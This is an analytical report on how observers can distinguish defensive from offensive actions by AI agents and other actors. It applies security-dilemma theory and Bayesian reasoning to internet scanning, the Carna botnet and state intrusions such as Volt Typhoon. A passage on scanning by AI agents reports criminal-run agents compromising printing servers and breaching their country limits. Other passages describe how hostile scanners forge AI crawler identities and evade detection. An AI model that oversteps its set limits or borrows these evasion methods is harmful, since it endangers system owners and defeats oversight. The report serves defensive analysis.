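# Distinguishing defensive from offensive actions taken by AI agents

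## How an observer can tell defence from attack

AI agents are software systems, most of them built on language models, that pursue a goal by acting on computers without a person directing each step. Some of their actions can serve either defence or attack. An agent may probe a network to find its weak points before an attacker does, or to attack the network itself. It may gather computing power as a reserve for emergencies or to overwhelm someone else, and it may shut down another agent because that agent is dangerous or because it is in the way. The observer is whoever has to judge such an action, usually its target, and can see what the agent does but has to guess why.

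How far an observer can tell, from what it can see, whether a step serves defence or attack is an older question than AI. Students of international relations call it offense-defense distinguishability, and diplomats were already quarrelling over it at the disarmament talks of the 1930s. Their theory is about states, but all it needs is two kinds of party. A security-seeking agent wants to be safe and gains nothing it values from harming others. A hostile agent would harm or exploit others if it could do so at acceptable cost. ("Agent" here can mean a state, a company or a program.)

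Mistaking a greedy state for an insecure one, or the reverse, has serious consequences. Glaser (2024), writing about China and Russia in *Fear Factor*, gives the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, which is to deter it. There is no such simple advice for dealing with an insecure state, because the security dilemma applies.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one party takes to be safer make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. John Herz identified it in 1950, but most later work builds on the version in political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis points out that people can make themselves safer without endangering anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows or avoiding dark streets, and only criminals have reason to mind. States have fewer such options. Britain needed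 a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy strong enough for that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. British ministers between the wars did not want to make Japan insecure, but the navy's capabilities threatened Japan regardless of their intentions.

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, which is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He splits this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attacking forces. The answer shapes arms races. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer its neighbour's build-up with a smaller one, the neighbour's reply is smaller again, and the race dies out. The second question is whether, with the forces at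 hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. This matters most in crises, because if striking first has the advantage, even a state that wants only to keep what it has is under pressure to attack.

The other variable is distinguishability, which Jervis calls differentiation. It concerns whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. Jervis considers this variable more important, because an advantage for the defence only reduces the security dilemma, whereas a clear difference between defensive and offensive postures "comes close to abolishing it". A state can then make itself safer without making others less safe. Peaceful states can also recognise one another, get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and identify which weapons to ban by treaty.

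Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma exists, but states may find compatible ways to be secure |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors, and there is warning | Doubly stable |

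Jervis finds no case that fits the doubly dangerous world completely, though Europe before 1914 comes near it. Most of history belongs in the world where defence is easier but fortifications come with mobile armies that could also attack. By 1914, trenches and machine guns had in fact given the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood this technology, but they acted on the mistaken belief that attack had the advantage.

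Jervis's best illustration of distinguishability comes from nuclear weapons. A land-based missile of the 1970s could destroy cities in retaliation or the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a large stock was compatible with either aim. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and of little use for hunting other submarines, so a state could build as many as it liked without giving its rival a military reason to respond. Jervis adds that this stops being true once either side thinks that numbers bring political leverage or that limited nuclear strikes are possible.

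### The objection that most weapons serve both purposes

The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the interwar disarmament talks, thought it hopeless to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, because the answer depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit offensive weapons and failed. Later scholars raised the same objection, and *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) puts it first in the "standard litany" of criticisms of the theory, citing critics who include Jack Levy, John Mearsheimer and Colin Gray. Lynn-Jones agrees that weapons are often hard to classify, but argues that the theory can still make claims about what happens when conquest is easy or hard. This defends the theory's claims about the offense-defense balance, but it doesn't help an observer tell whether a neighbouring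 state is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

Jervis had already conceded much of this. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Tanks carried the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but a proper French reserve of tanks would have been the best way to stop it. Peaceful and aggressive states may also each want both kinds of weapon. A peaceful state may want offensive arms because defence is too expensive, because it might have to retake lost ground, or because it has promised to help an ally. An aggressor wants defensive arms to guard one frontier while it attacks across another, much as criminals, in Jervis's example, can use bulletproof vests as well as policemen can.

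Jervis still thinks some cases can be told apart. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, had answered Madariaga's side that practical people can recognise what lies on either side of a blurred line, and Jervis gives some examples. A thing that cannot move, such as a fort, cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Weapons and strategies that work only by surprise are almost always offensive. Lynn-Jones adds bridging equipment, which is mainly useful for getting an attacking army across rivers inside enemy territory. Jervis's discussion of tanks offers a deeper test, which compares how much an attacker and a defender each need a weapon without settling whether the weapon itself is offensive or defensive. France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, whereas Germany needed them even if France had none, because nothing else could break the French lines.

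So the objection shows that weapons cannot be divided into offensive and defensive kinds. But it is compatible with the weaker claim that some things are more common among aggressors than among everyone else, which is all an observer needs.

### What changes when the thing judged is an action

An observer can judge an action by its target, time and method, and by whether the target's owner gave permission. Weapons were ambiguous largely because observers had to judge them before seeing them used. Jervis writes that the character of a weapon often depends on the setting and on how its owner uses it. The same is true of a program that guesses passwords. Having a copy is evidence of almost nothing, since both security staff and thieves keep one. There is no cause for concern if a company's own staff run it against the company's accounts on an afternoon they have announced. But if an unknown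 machine runs it against a hospital at night, the hospital has reason to suspect an attack.

An observer can check whether an AI agent asked permission before it acted. Computers have owners, most of whom are backed by law, and the agent can ask them. Permission has little place in the theory of states, because the security dilemma arises under what Jervis calls anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to make and enforce rules. No one could license a navy, so the British and German admiralties never had this kind of evidence about each other.

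Actions are also harder to classify as defensive or offensive than weapons are. Fleets take years to build, which provides the warning time Jervis describes, but software can act within seconds. An observer may see only a few log entries from an operation, or see the whole operation without knowing who is behind it. A hostile agent that knows how observers judge actions can choose its methods to mislead them. It can also act under someone else's name, which is easier than disguising an armoured division as a line of forts.

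### The inference

Bayes' rule gives the exact form of what an observer should conclude. The observer starts with a prior, the probability it gave to the agent's being hostile before the action. It then needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a hostile agent takes such an action than a security-seeking one:

likelihood ratio = P(action | hostile) ÷ P(action | security-seeking)

The rule is simplest in odds: the odds of hostility after the action equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

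Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is hostile, then sees it take an action with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that hostile agents are three times as likely to take it as security-seeking ones. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a 25% probability that the agent is hostile. Among 1,000 such agents, 100 would be hostile and 900 security-seeking. If 60% of the hostile agents and 20% of the security-seeking ones take the action, that makes 60 hostile agents and 180 security-seeking ones, so three quarters of the agents that take it are not hostile.

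A second act with the same ratio brings the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the two acts are independent given the agent's aims, meaning that once the observer knows whether the agent is hostile, the first act doesn't change the probability of the second. Often the acts aren't independent. If an agent runs the same check every Monday because its operator scheduled it, the second check adds almost no evidence. An observer who still multiplies the odds by 3 every week is counting one fact repeatedly, and will be almost certain of an attack by the end of the quarter.

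Inaction is also evidence. With the same numbers, 40% of hostile agents and 80% of the others refrain, so if an agent had the chance to act and did not, the observer should lower the probability that it is hostile from 10% to about 5%.

When the likelihood ratio is 1, the action carries no information about aims, however frightening it looks. If every competent defender and every competent attacker would take a certain step, seeing it should leave the observer's prior unchanged. Jervis had observed in an earlier book that states tend to assume the worst when they cannot read motives from armaments. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that this is a logical error, because an assessment should not change without new information.

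An action has a high ratio when a security-seeking agent would have little use for it. According to Jervis, states look for such actions. A railway or port with no commercial value, for example, alarms the neighbours more than a profitable one. Neville Chamberlain reasoned the same way in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that German rearmament was defensive. Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so Chamberlain questioned why it wanted more arms.

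Chamberlain was right about Germany, but this kind of reasoning has a built-in bias. Jervis warns that states underestimate how much they threaten others. An observer that cannot see itself as a threat won't see why a frightened neighbour would take precautions against it, so it will set the denominator of the ratio too low. In the example above, if the observer thinks only 5% of security-seeking agents would take the action, when the true figure is 20%, it will use a ratio of 12 instead of 3. After one act, it will be 57% sure of hostility instead of 25%.

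### Two ways an action can alarm

An action can alarm an observer by changing what the observer believes about the agent's aims, or by increasing the harm the agent could do if hostile, even when those beliefs stay the same. The British navy, for example, alarmed countries that had no quarrel with Britain and no new evidence about its aims, because the navy increased the damage Britain could do if it chose to.

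The danger an observer faces is roughly the probability that the agent is hostile times the harm it could then do. If the probability is 10% and the harm is 100 units, the expected loss is 10. An action with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 25% and the expected loss to 25. An action with a likelihood ratio of 1 that gives the agent lasting access to the observer's backups leaves the probability at 10% but might raise the harm to 250, so the expected loss is also 25. The observer has equal reason to worry in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, an explanation might help if the observer can check it. In the second, even a true explanation does not help, and the observer will want the access closed.

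Capability also matters because aims change. Jervis lists several ways in which international politics differs from a simple game of trust, one of which is that leaders cannot bind their successors. A program's aims are at least as easy to change, because its operator can give it new instructions and an intruder can take it over. If a friendly agent holds a backup key, whoever controls that agent next year will have the key too.

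A kind of defensive action "unavoidably looks aggressive" if every effective way of achieving its defensive purpose includes a step that either makes the observer think hostility more likely or increases the harm the agent could do if it were hostile. The definition is limited to effective methods because there is nearly always some harmless step towards safety, though it may not work. A householder has a harmless method that does work, which is to put bars on the windows. Ben Buchanan's idea of a cybersecurity dilemma, in which states enter one another's networks for their own defence, is a claim that some defensive purposes can't be achieved by any harmless method.

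An action can fail this test by a little or a lot. A step with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 technically fails, but it would not worry a sensible observer.

### Five features to check

An observer can check each of the following cases against the same five features. The list is this report's own, though earlier versions of some parts appear in Jervis's work.

- Authorisation: whether someone entitled to permit the action has done so. An agent's operator can permit work on the operator's machines but not on a stranger's.
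- Whose system the action touches: the agent's own, its principal's (the person or organisation it works for), or another party's. Keeping the other side out of one's territory is what Jervis calls the essence of defence.
- Reversibility: whether the owner can undo the effects, how fast and at what cost.
- Openness about who is acting and why. Jervis's remark about weapons that depend on surprise belongs here, as does the ban on concealed weapons that he mentions alongside it.
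- Limits of scope and time: whether the action stops at a known set of machines, a known kind of data and a known date. The nearest military relative is the short-range aircraft, which can cover an attack but cannot reach deep into enemy land.

Authorisation and openness mostly help an observer judge an agent's intent, since a hostile agent has more to lose by asking permission or giving its name. Reversibility and limits mostly affect how much harm the agent can do. An agent whose access ends on Friday can do less damage than one whose access has no end, whatever it wants. Whose system the action touches matters for both intent and harm, because a security-seeking agent has less reason to be on other people's machines, and being there gives it more to break.

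None of these features settles a case alone, and a hostile agent can fake some of them. A thief with a stolen password appears to have authorisation, and an agent that gives a false name appears open until someone checks the name. Even real authorisation doesn't settle the matter, since an owner may authorise something foolish or cruel, and an unauthorised act may save everyone's data. Features are more useful to check when they are harder for hostile agents to fake, which can change as those agents learn what observers look for.

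### What it costs to be convincing

Even a security-seeking agent that knows all this often does not choose the version of each action that looks most innocent. The literature on reassurance, which studies how states convince others that their aims are peaceful, explains why.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, considers a signal credible if a dishonest sender would be unlikely to send it. In the terms used above, its likelihood ratio is well below 1. Sending the signal must hurt dishonest senders, and ideally only them. A promise works this way if the sender is punished for breaking it and loses nothing by keeping it. Yoder finds few such signals in reassurance. Scholars usually propose signals such as cutting forces, forgoing easy expansion or buying defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient, but these leave an honest sender more exposed to the observer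 or a third party. Honest senders therefore hold back, leaving only weak signals that dishonest senders can copy with little harm to themselves. Good behaviour by a party that is still weak is among the weakest signals, because a hostile state that expects to grow stronger also has reason to behave well until it does.

Kydd (2000) made a more hopeful argument in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. He used a formal model to show that costly signals can separate trustworthy actors from the rest if trustworthy actors will risk more to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested his model in a laboratory with 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates. Two players chose twice whether to cooperate, without knowing each other's type. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.67 for exploiting a cooperative partner,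 while a hostile player earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for exploiting. Both got $0.33 if neither cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. With these payoffs, a benign player in a single round should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be benign. The first round, with payoffs between a fifth and twice those of the second, gave players a chance to signal their type.

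In theory, small first-round stakes are useless because hostile players will cooperate as bait, and very large stakes deter benign players too. Kydd's model predicts that, however low the initial trust, there is a range in between where only benign players cooperate. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, the subjects' behaviour shifted in the predicted directions. Benign players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, although fewer of them were willing to send one at the highest stakes. But when players knew that a partner had only a one in three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players still ended in conflict 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. The subjects were students playing for small sums, and the percentages will not carry over to states or software. Still, the experiment was deliberately designed to favour cooperation,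 so the frequent conflict between benign players is evidence against expecting good intentions to be recognised.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states have difficulty showing they are benign in Jervis's "doubly stable" world, where defence has the advantage and everyone can tell it from offence. That world may be safe, but greedy states buy defensive arms there too, so buying them proves little, and a state has to make large concessions to show its motives. He argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only where offence and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

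The five features can also weaken a defence. An agent that asks the owner's permission before cleaning an infected machine gives the infection time to spread, and one that announces who it is and what it is looking for tells a real attacker what to hide. Strict limits leave some machines unchecked, and a quarantine that is easy to lift is also easy for the wrong party to lift. An observer should consider how serious these drawbacks are for the action in question, because they vary a great deal. If an open and limited version would have worked almost as well, the choice of a secret and unlimited one is a fairly good reason to suspect the agent. Secrecy is much weaker evidence when openness would have ruined the defence, because a security-seeking agent would have kept quiet too.

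## Internet scans by researchers and by attackers

Scanning a computer from outside is the mildest way to probe it. The scanner only sends messages that any stranger can send and records the replies, whereas reconnaissance from inside a network requires an intrusion first. Universities, security companies and criminals all run outside scans, often with the same software.

### What a port scan sends and receives

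A computer on the internet has an address and some 65,000 numbered ports on which its programs can accept connections. Websites, for example, conventionally use ports 80 and 443. To learn whether a port is open, a scanner sends it a SYN packet, the short message that begins an ordinary connection. *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection* (2010) describes the exchange that follows. An open port replies with a SYN-ACK packet, which accepts the connection, and a closed port replies with a reset packet, which refuses it. An ordinary visitor would answer the SYN-ACK with a third packet, completing the three-way handshake. The scanner sends a reset instead, because the SYN-ACK has already shown that the port is open. Normal system logs do not record the exchange, since the handshake never finished.

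A SYN packet contains addresses, port numbers and some technical settings, but no field for the sender's purpose. Two scanners that run the same program therefore send packets that differ only in their addresses and a few arbitrary numbers. Many scanners run ZMap, a free program released in 2013 that can send 1.488 million packets a second over a gigabit line, enough to try one port on every IPv4 address in under an hour. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, attribute 35.4% of all internet-wide TCP scan packets in the first quarter of 2024 to it. They count 307 research papers based on ZMap data, but none of the 100 networks that send the most ZMap traffic belongs to a university. Companies such as Palo Alto Networks use ZMap to tell customers which of their machines are exposed. Between 2021 and 2023, variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets (networks of hijacked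 devices) also began using it.

For years ZMap put the number 54321 in a header field of every packet. Mazel and Strullu (2019) point out in *Identifying and characterizing ZMap scans* that this made its traffic easy to recognise. But the number didn't reveal the purpose of a scan, and anyone could delete it from the code. In early 2024 ZMap began filling the field with random numbers by default.

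### How much scanning is hostile

An observer who knew what share of scanners were hostile would not have to estimate a prior and a likelihood ratio separately. Researchers try to measure scanning with network telescopes, which record traffic sent to blocks of unused addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so all the traffic they receive is unsolicited.

Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, rented 336 machines from five cloud providers in April 2025 and set them to receive traffic without replying. The machines received about 5.7 million packets a day, roughly 17,000 for each address, or one every five seconds. Some of these packets were by-products of attacks on others, but probes are still so common that an owner learns little from receiving one. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) cites a rise in scanning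 from 11 million packets a day in 2015 to 345 million in 2024.

Identifying who is responsible is much harder. Kempen and colleagues traced about 5.9 million connection attempts to well-known scanning services, such as Shodan, Censys and Shadowserver, by looking up the names registered for the senders' addresses. If each attempt took at least one packet, these services sent somewhat over 5% of the traffic. The rest includes attackers, but also researchers and companies who registered no recognisable name. Results from one telescope may also not hold for another. Kempen and colleagues compared theirs with two conventional telescopes and found 941,000 scanners in all, only 0.6% of which appeared at all three.

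The share also depends on whether one counts addresses or traffic. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) reports that at one telescope on the newer, IPv6 internet, organisations dedicated to scanning held 90% of the source addresses, but two networks, Amazon's and the Chinese academic network CERNET, sent 80% of the traffic.

GreyNoise, a security company that sells classifications of scanning addresses, has more recent figures from its own sensors. Its *Ghost Fleet* describes 242,666 new addresses, registered in Hong Kong, that appeared in one week of March 2026. GreyNoise classed 99.7% of them as "unknown" because they never completed a handshake. A sender can write any return address on a SYN packet, but the reply goes to the real owner of that address, so only a sender that completes the handshake has shown that the address is its own. GreyNoise classed 362 of the 702 addresses that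 did complete it as malicious, which is about half, but those 702 are a very unusual 0.3% of the total.

A week earlier, scans of industrial control systems had jumped by 513%. In *At The Edge Clear* (2026), GreyNoise judges the surge mostly benign because most of it looked like the work of known types of scanning platform, though such a jump can look like preparation for sabotage. In other cases, the intent remains uncertain even when an analyst can see a whole campaign. According to SecurityWeek, GreyNoise believes that researchers or bug hunters ran a campaign of automated probes over Christmas 2025, but does not rule out "grey-hat" hackers, who break rules without clearly meaning harm. An "unknown" label does not suggest that a scan is harmless, since a GreyNoise executive has said that more than half of the most dangerous exploitation comes from previously unknown infrastructure.

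There is no trustworthy general figure for the share of scanning that is hostile. An observer can be fairly confident that the share is neither close to zero nor close to one, so a single SYN packet is very weak evidence of whether the scanner is hostile.

### ZMap's good practice and the 2012 census

Durumeric and colleagues make six recommendations for people who scan the internet. Scanners should send no more packets, and send them no faster, than the research needs. They should state their intent in the public records for their addresses and on a website, offer a simple way to opt out, and test new code on their own systems first. They should also warn their local network staff and report the security problems they find. Some harmless handshakes with SSH, a remote login service, appear in the target's logs as failed login attempts, which can make an innocent scan look worse than it is,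 so Durumeric and colleagues advise checking for this in advance.

They do not present the list as a set of duties. A narrow exception is research that tracks a particular attacker. The researcher may do better to scan anonymously, and may have to ignore opt-outs because the attacker would otherwise use them.

*Internet Census 2012* describes a scan that followed many of these rules but ran on devices its anonymous author had accessed without permission. The author had discovered that hundreds of thousands of routers and set-top boxes accepted logins such as "root" with the password "root". The author's program logged in to these devices, installed a small scanner on each and used it to look for more. At its peak, the resulting botnet, named Carna, ran on about 420,000 devices. It scanned the whole IPv4 internet repeatedly between March and December 2012.

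As a precaution, the author made the scanner run at the lowest priority, try only about ten addresses a second and disappear when the device restarted. The author also avoided industrial controls, ignored the traffic passing through the routers and left a file on each device with an explanation and a contact address. When a malicious botnet called Aidra began to take over the same devices, the author closed their login ports until the next restart to keep it out.

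Rapid7's *Internet Census 2012 thoughts* (2013) describes the census botnet as one of the few formed with good intentions. But Mark Schloesser, a security researcher at Rapid7, told SecurityWeek that the method was "highly illegal in most countries".

The owner of one of these routers would have had good reason to suspect an attack, because Aidra was entering the same machines and an attacker could leave a file with a contact address as easily as a researcher could. The botnet could also have done harm, and the author's motives matter less to that danger. For months, an unidentified person could control 420,000 machines in other people's homes and offices. If the author had lost control of them or decided to misuse them, the file would not have protected their owners.

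Mapping the internet also didn't require an intrusion on this scale. Fast scanners that ran on a single machine existed years before ZMap, although they were harder to use. The author's explanation is that it would be fun to command hundreds of thousands of devices with a click. The targets of the scans were also worse off than those of an ordinary survey, because the probes came from strangers' routers all over the world and were practically impossible to block by address.

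### Which signs a hostile scanner can copy

A security team that sees a SYN packet can wait for more evidence, or look for it. Much of it is cheap to fake.

*Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke et al., 2023) proposes a standard way for researchers to identify their scans. The scanner either publishes a short file with a contact and a description of the measurement, at a fixed location on a web server at its own address, or puts a link to the description inside the probe. The paper acknowledges that a hostile scanner can lie in either place, and can even name an innocent third party, who then receives the complaints. It advises recipients who cannot confirm the information to treat the probe as if it had none. Forgery is harder when the link is both included in the probe and published through records tied to the sending address, because the forger then needs control of the address or its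 records.

Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI companies, give a name with each request. GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* describes scanners that used the names of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity crawlers in July and August 2026 while asking websites for files of passwords and access keys. The false name for Anthropic's crawler matched the real one exactly. But all four companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 addresses that sent the false requests was on those lists. The scanners also never requested robots.txt, the file in which a site sets out its rules for crawlers, whereas Anthropic's real crawler requested it more than anything else. The forgers could add a request for robots.txt with one line of code, but they would have to break into Anthropic's systems or its network to send traffic from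 its addresses.

Even a verified address only shows who is scanning, not why. A hostile agent can register a company with an ordinary name, publish its real addresses and offer an opt-out. Honouring the opt-outs would exclude only the few targets that ask, and these probably watch their logs most closely, so the agent might have avoided them anyway.

A slow scan rate is weak evidence of intent, because researchers are advised to scan slowly to avoid burdening the target and attackers do the same to avoid detection. Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data*, compared 192 million network telescope packets from 2021 and 2025. They found more delays of 1 to 100 milliseconds between packets in 2025, which they interpret as deliberate evasion. Some of the delay may be evasion, but a scanner following ZMap's advice would also spread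 out its packets.

The breadth of a scan is more useful evidence of intent. Mazel and Strullu suggest that administrators set aside indiscriminate scans of the whole internet and concentrate on those aimed at their own network. A focused scan without the owner's permission suggests a specific interest in the target. An attacker can hide that interest by scanning the whole internet, but this takes more traffic and time.

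The best evidence of a scanner's purpose is what it does after a port answers. *Spoki* (2021) describes a network telescope that replies to SYN packets, and about a third of the scanning hosts it answered came back to continue the connection. Coming back isn't hostile in itself, since researchers do it to find out what service is running. But a survey doesn't require asking for a password file or trying stolen logins, so doing either suggests an attack. An agent trying to break in can't easily avoid such actions, but it can scan from one address and attack from another a month later, or let someone else do the scanning.

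### Scanning by AI agents

GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* documents an attacker who used someone else's scans. On 31 August 2026, a probably Russian-speaking operator began to develop attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The operator then ran hundreds of AI agents, powered by a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software, and compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. The first real victim was compromised less than four hours after the work began. To find targets, the operator queried Netlas.io, a commercial service that scans the internet and lets customers search the results. A routine scan by a legitimate company can therefore add to the harm others are able to do, even if the scan is not evidence of wrongdoing by the company.

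The operator had also given the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they compromised nine installations in South Africa and five in Brazil, both on the list. GreyNoise does not know why. If agents can exceed limits that a criminal imposed out of self-interest, a defender's promise to keep its scanning agent within announced limits needs some technical enforcement.

It is less clear how much ordinary scanning AI agents do. Carbajal and colleagues describe the traffic in their data as AI-assisted, but they measured packet rates, timing, ports and the spread of addresses. An ordinary script could produce the same patterns, and a SYN packet looks the same whether or not a language model directed the scan.

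Some proposals would deal with the forged names by having agents identify themselves cryptographically. An agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published. Someone who copies the name without the key fails the check. Signatures would also help where address lists don't, for instance when an agent runs on rented machines whose addresses keep changing. But they fit web requests better than port scans, because networks may discard SYN packets carrying extra data, as Vyncke et al. warn. A signature, like an address, proves only who is responsible, and a hostile agent can obtain its own key or not sign at all.

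### Ambiguous by nature or by habit

A target that sees only the first packet of a scan can't tell whether it came from a researcher or an attacker. Scanning as a whole is ambiguous largely because honest scanners don't habitually identify themselves in a way that targets can verify, though most could do so with little effort. Censys scans openly, and networks that object can block it. Durumeric and colleagues report that even in bad cases, this blocking hides less than 5% of services from the scanner. Few agents that aim to improve security therefore have a strong reason to scan in secret, apart from researchers tracking an attacker.

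An unverified scan is more suspicious when more benign scanners make themselves verifiable. Suppose observers can verify 20% of benign scanners and 1% of hostile ones. An unverified scan then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which hardly justifies an analyst's attention. If observers could verify 90% of the benign scanners, the ratio would be 0.99 ÷ 0.10, or about 10. A single university that publishes its addresses lets observers recognize its own scans as benign, but this does almost nothing to expose attackers, who stand out only when most benign scanners do the same.

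## Intrusions that states carry out to defend themselves

Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states need to break into rivals' computers for their own defence, to learn what attacks the rivals are preparing. An honest scanner loses little by publishing its addresses, but a state cannot disclose such an intrusion or ask permission for it, because the rival would remove the intruder and change its plans. If Buchanan is right, better habits, such as disclosing activity and asking permission, will not remove the ambiguity between defensive and offensive intrusions.

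### Buchanan's argument

Buchanan first argues that a state that wants to be able to attack a rival's networks in a war has to break into them during peacetime, even if it wants the option only as a deterrent or a contingency plan. States can build tanks and missiles at home and send them abroad when they need them. But to write a program that does serious damage to a chosen network, they usually have to enter that network first to learn how it works. This takes a long time, and the program rarely works on any other target.

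The most damaging attacks so far have required long preparation. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, cite Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges after months or years of espionage inside Iranian networks. The same code could not have attacked North Korean centrifuges. After hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015, investigators concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance, more than their tools or expertise. Attacks that flood a website with traffic need no such preparation, but they have done much less harm.

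States also prepare attacks they hope never to carry out. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of Buchanan's book, recounts Operation Nitro Zeus, in which American hackers entered Iran's financial, transport and air-defence systems in case diplomacy over its nuclear programme failed.

Buchanan argues that intrusion also helps defence. A government inside an adversary's network can learn which servers the adversary attacks from and block them. It can study the adversary's malicious code and search its own systems for traces of it. If the adversary plans to exploit a flaw that nobody else knows about, the government can have it repaired first. Companies and charities violate the law if they break into their attackers' computers, but governments can do it, even before anyone has attacked them.

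Finally, Buchanan argues that every intrusion into an important network threatens its owner, whatever the intruder wants. Hackers wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, at Sony Pictures and at the Sands casino company, and Buchanan points out that they needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires. An intruder that only wants to watch therefore already has the access it would need to destroy data, so even an intrusion with a likelihood ratio of 1 increases the harm the intruder could do. After Russian hackers entered Pentagon systems in 2015, US Defense Secretary Ash Carter similarly said that having anyone inside American networks was bad "whatever their motivation".

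The step about defence is the weakest in Buchanan's argument, because a state can do a great deal for its security without leaving its own network. *Roundtable 10-6* by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) collects three reviews of his book and his reply. In it, Rebecca Slayton cites Buchanan's own observation that most successful intrusions exploit known flaws, which the owners could in principle have patched. Buchanan also describes how the United States and Canada learn about threats by monitoring traffic on the internet's main routes, though he adds that states without this reach probably depend more on intrusions. His argument is therefore convincing only for learning what a skilled adversary plans to do before it acts, because patching doesn't provide that knowledge and monitoring provides only some of it.

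### How the NSA watched its attackers

In the mid-2000s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave the code name BYZANTINE HADES to a large set of Chinese intrusions into American networks. One of the groups responsible was BYZANTINE CANDOR. To learn more about this group, the agency's defenders asked for help from Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. Buchanan reconstructs what happened next from a document that Edward Snowden leaked. The unit first entered machines that the Chinese operators used as relays, and watched them at work. It then followed the operators back and entered five of the computers from which they launched their operations.

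The NSA found the source code of the group's new tools on those computers, along with information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials and employees of defence contractors. The agency could feed such discoveries into the automated system it uses to protect networks. This system can block hostile traffic, slow it, or let an attacker believe that an attack has succeeded when it never reached its target. By 2011 the NSA was using the system against 28 categories of threat. NSA documents describe how it foiled a BYZANTINE HADES attempt against four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

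These are the NSA's own success stories, and Buchanan does not show that the warning in that case came from the five computers. Still, the documents are better evidence of a defensive motive than a public statement would be, because the NSA wrote them for its own staff.

The Chinese operators had no such documents. If they had discovered the intrusion, they would have found that an unknown party controlled their machines and could wipe the disks or tamper with the tools. Knowing more about the NSA would not have reassured them, because the agency also had systems for sending malicious code to a target in response to a threat.

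Buchanan compares defensive intrusions with stationing troops in a rival's territory to get early warning of an attack. Sending the troops would be an invasion whatever their purpose, whereas entering a network counts as intelligence gathering, which states have long expected of one another. But a spy in a network can turn to sabotage much faster than most spies could in the past.

### Where watching and attacking part ways

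The stages of an intrusion explain why the target has such difficulty. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes these stages for Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued this advisory with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. The right-hand column of the table below adds what one would expect of an ordinary spy at each stage.

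| Stage | What Volt Typhoon typically does | What a spy does |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the network, its defences and its staff | The same |
| Entry | Exploits a flaw in a router, firewall or remote-access device that faces the internet | The same |
| Control | Obtains an administrator's password, then copies the database of all users' passwords | The same |
| Exploration | Logs in to other machines and reads their records | The same |
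| Use of the access | Looks for a route to the machines that run physical equipment, and tests it | Looks for valuable documents and messages, and copies them |

Spying and preparing for sabotage involve the same steps until the intruder controls the network, and the intruder's purpose can still change after that. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the hackers behind the first Ukrainian blackout began by spying and later decided to attack.

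The target sees little of any stage. Volt Typhoon logs in with real passwords, in some cases perhaps only during working hours, and explores with Windows' built-in administration tools. It probably cracks the stolen password database on its own computers, where the target cannot observe it, and it selectively deletes records of its activity. People in another country decide what to do with the access.

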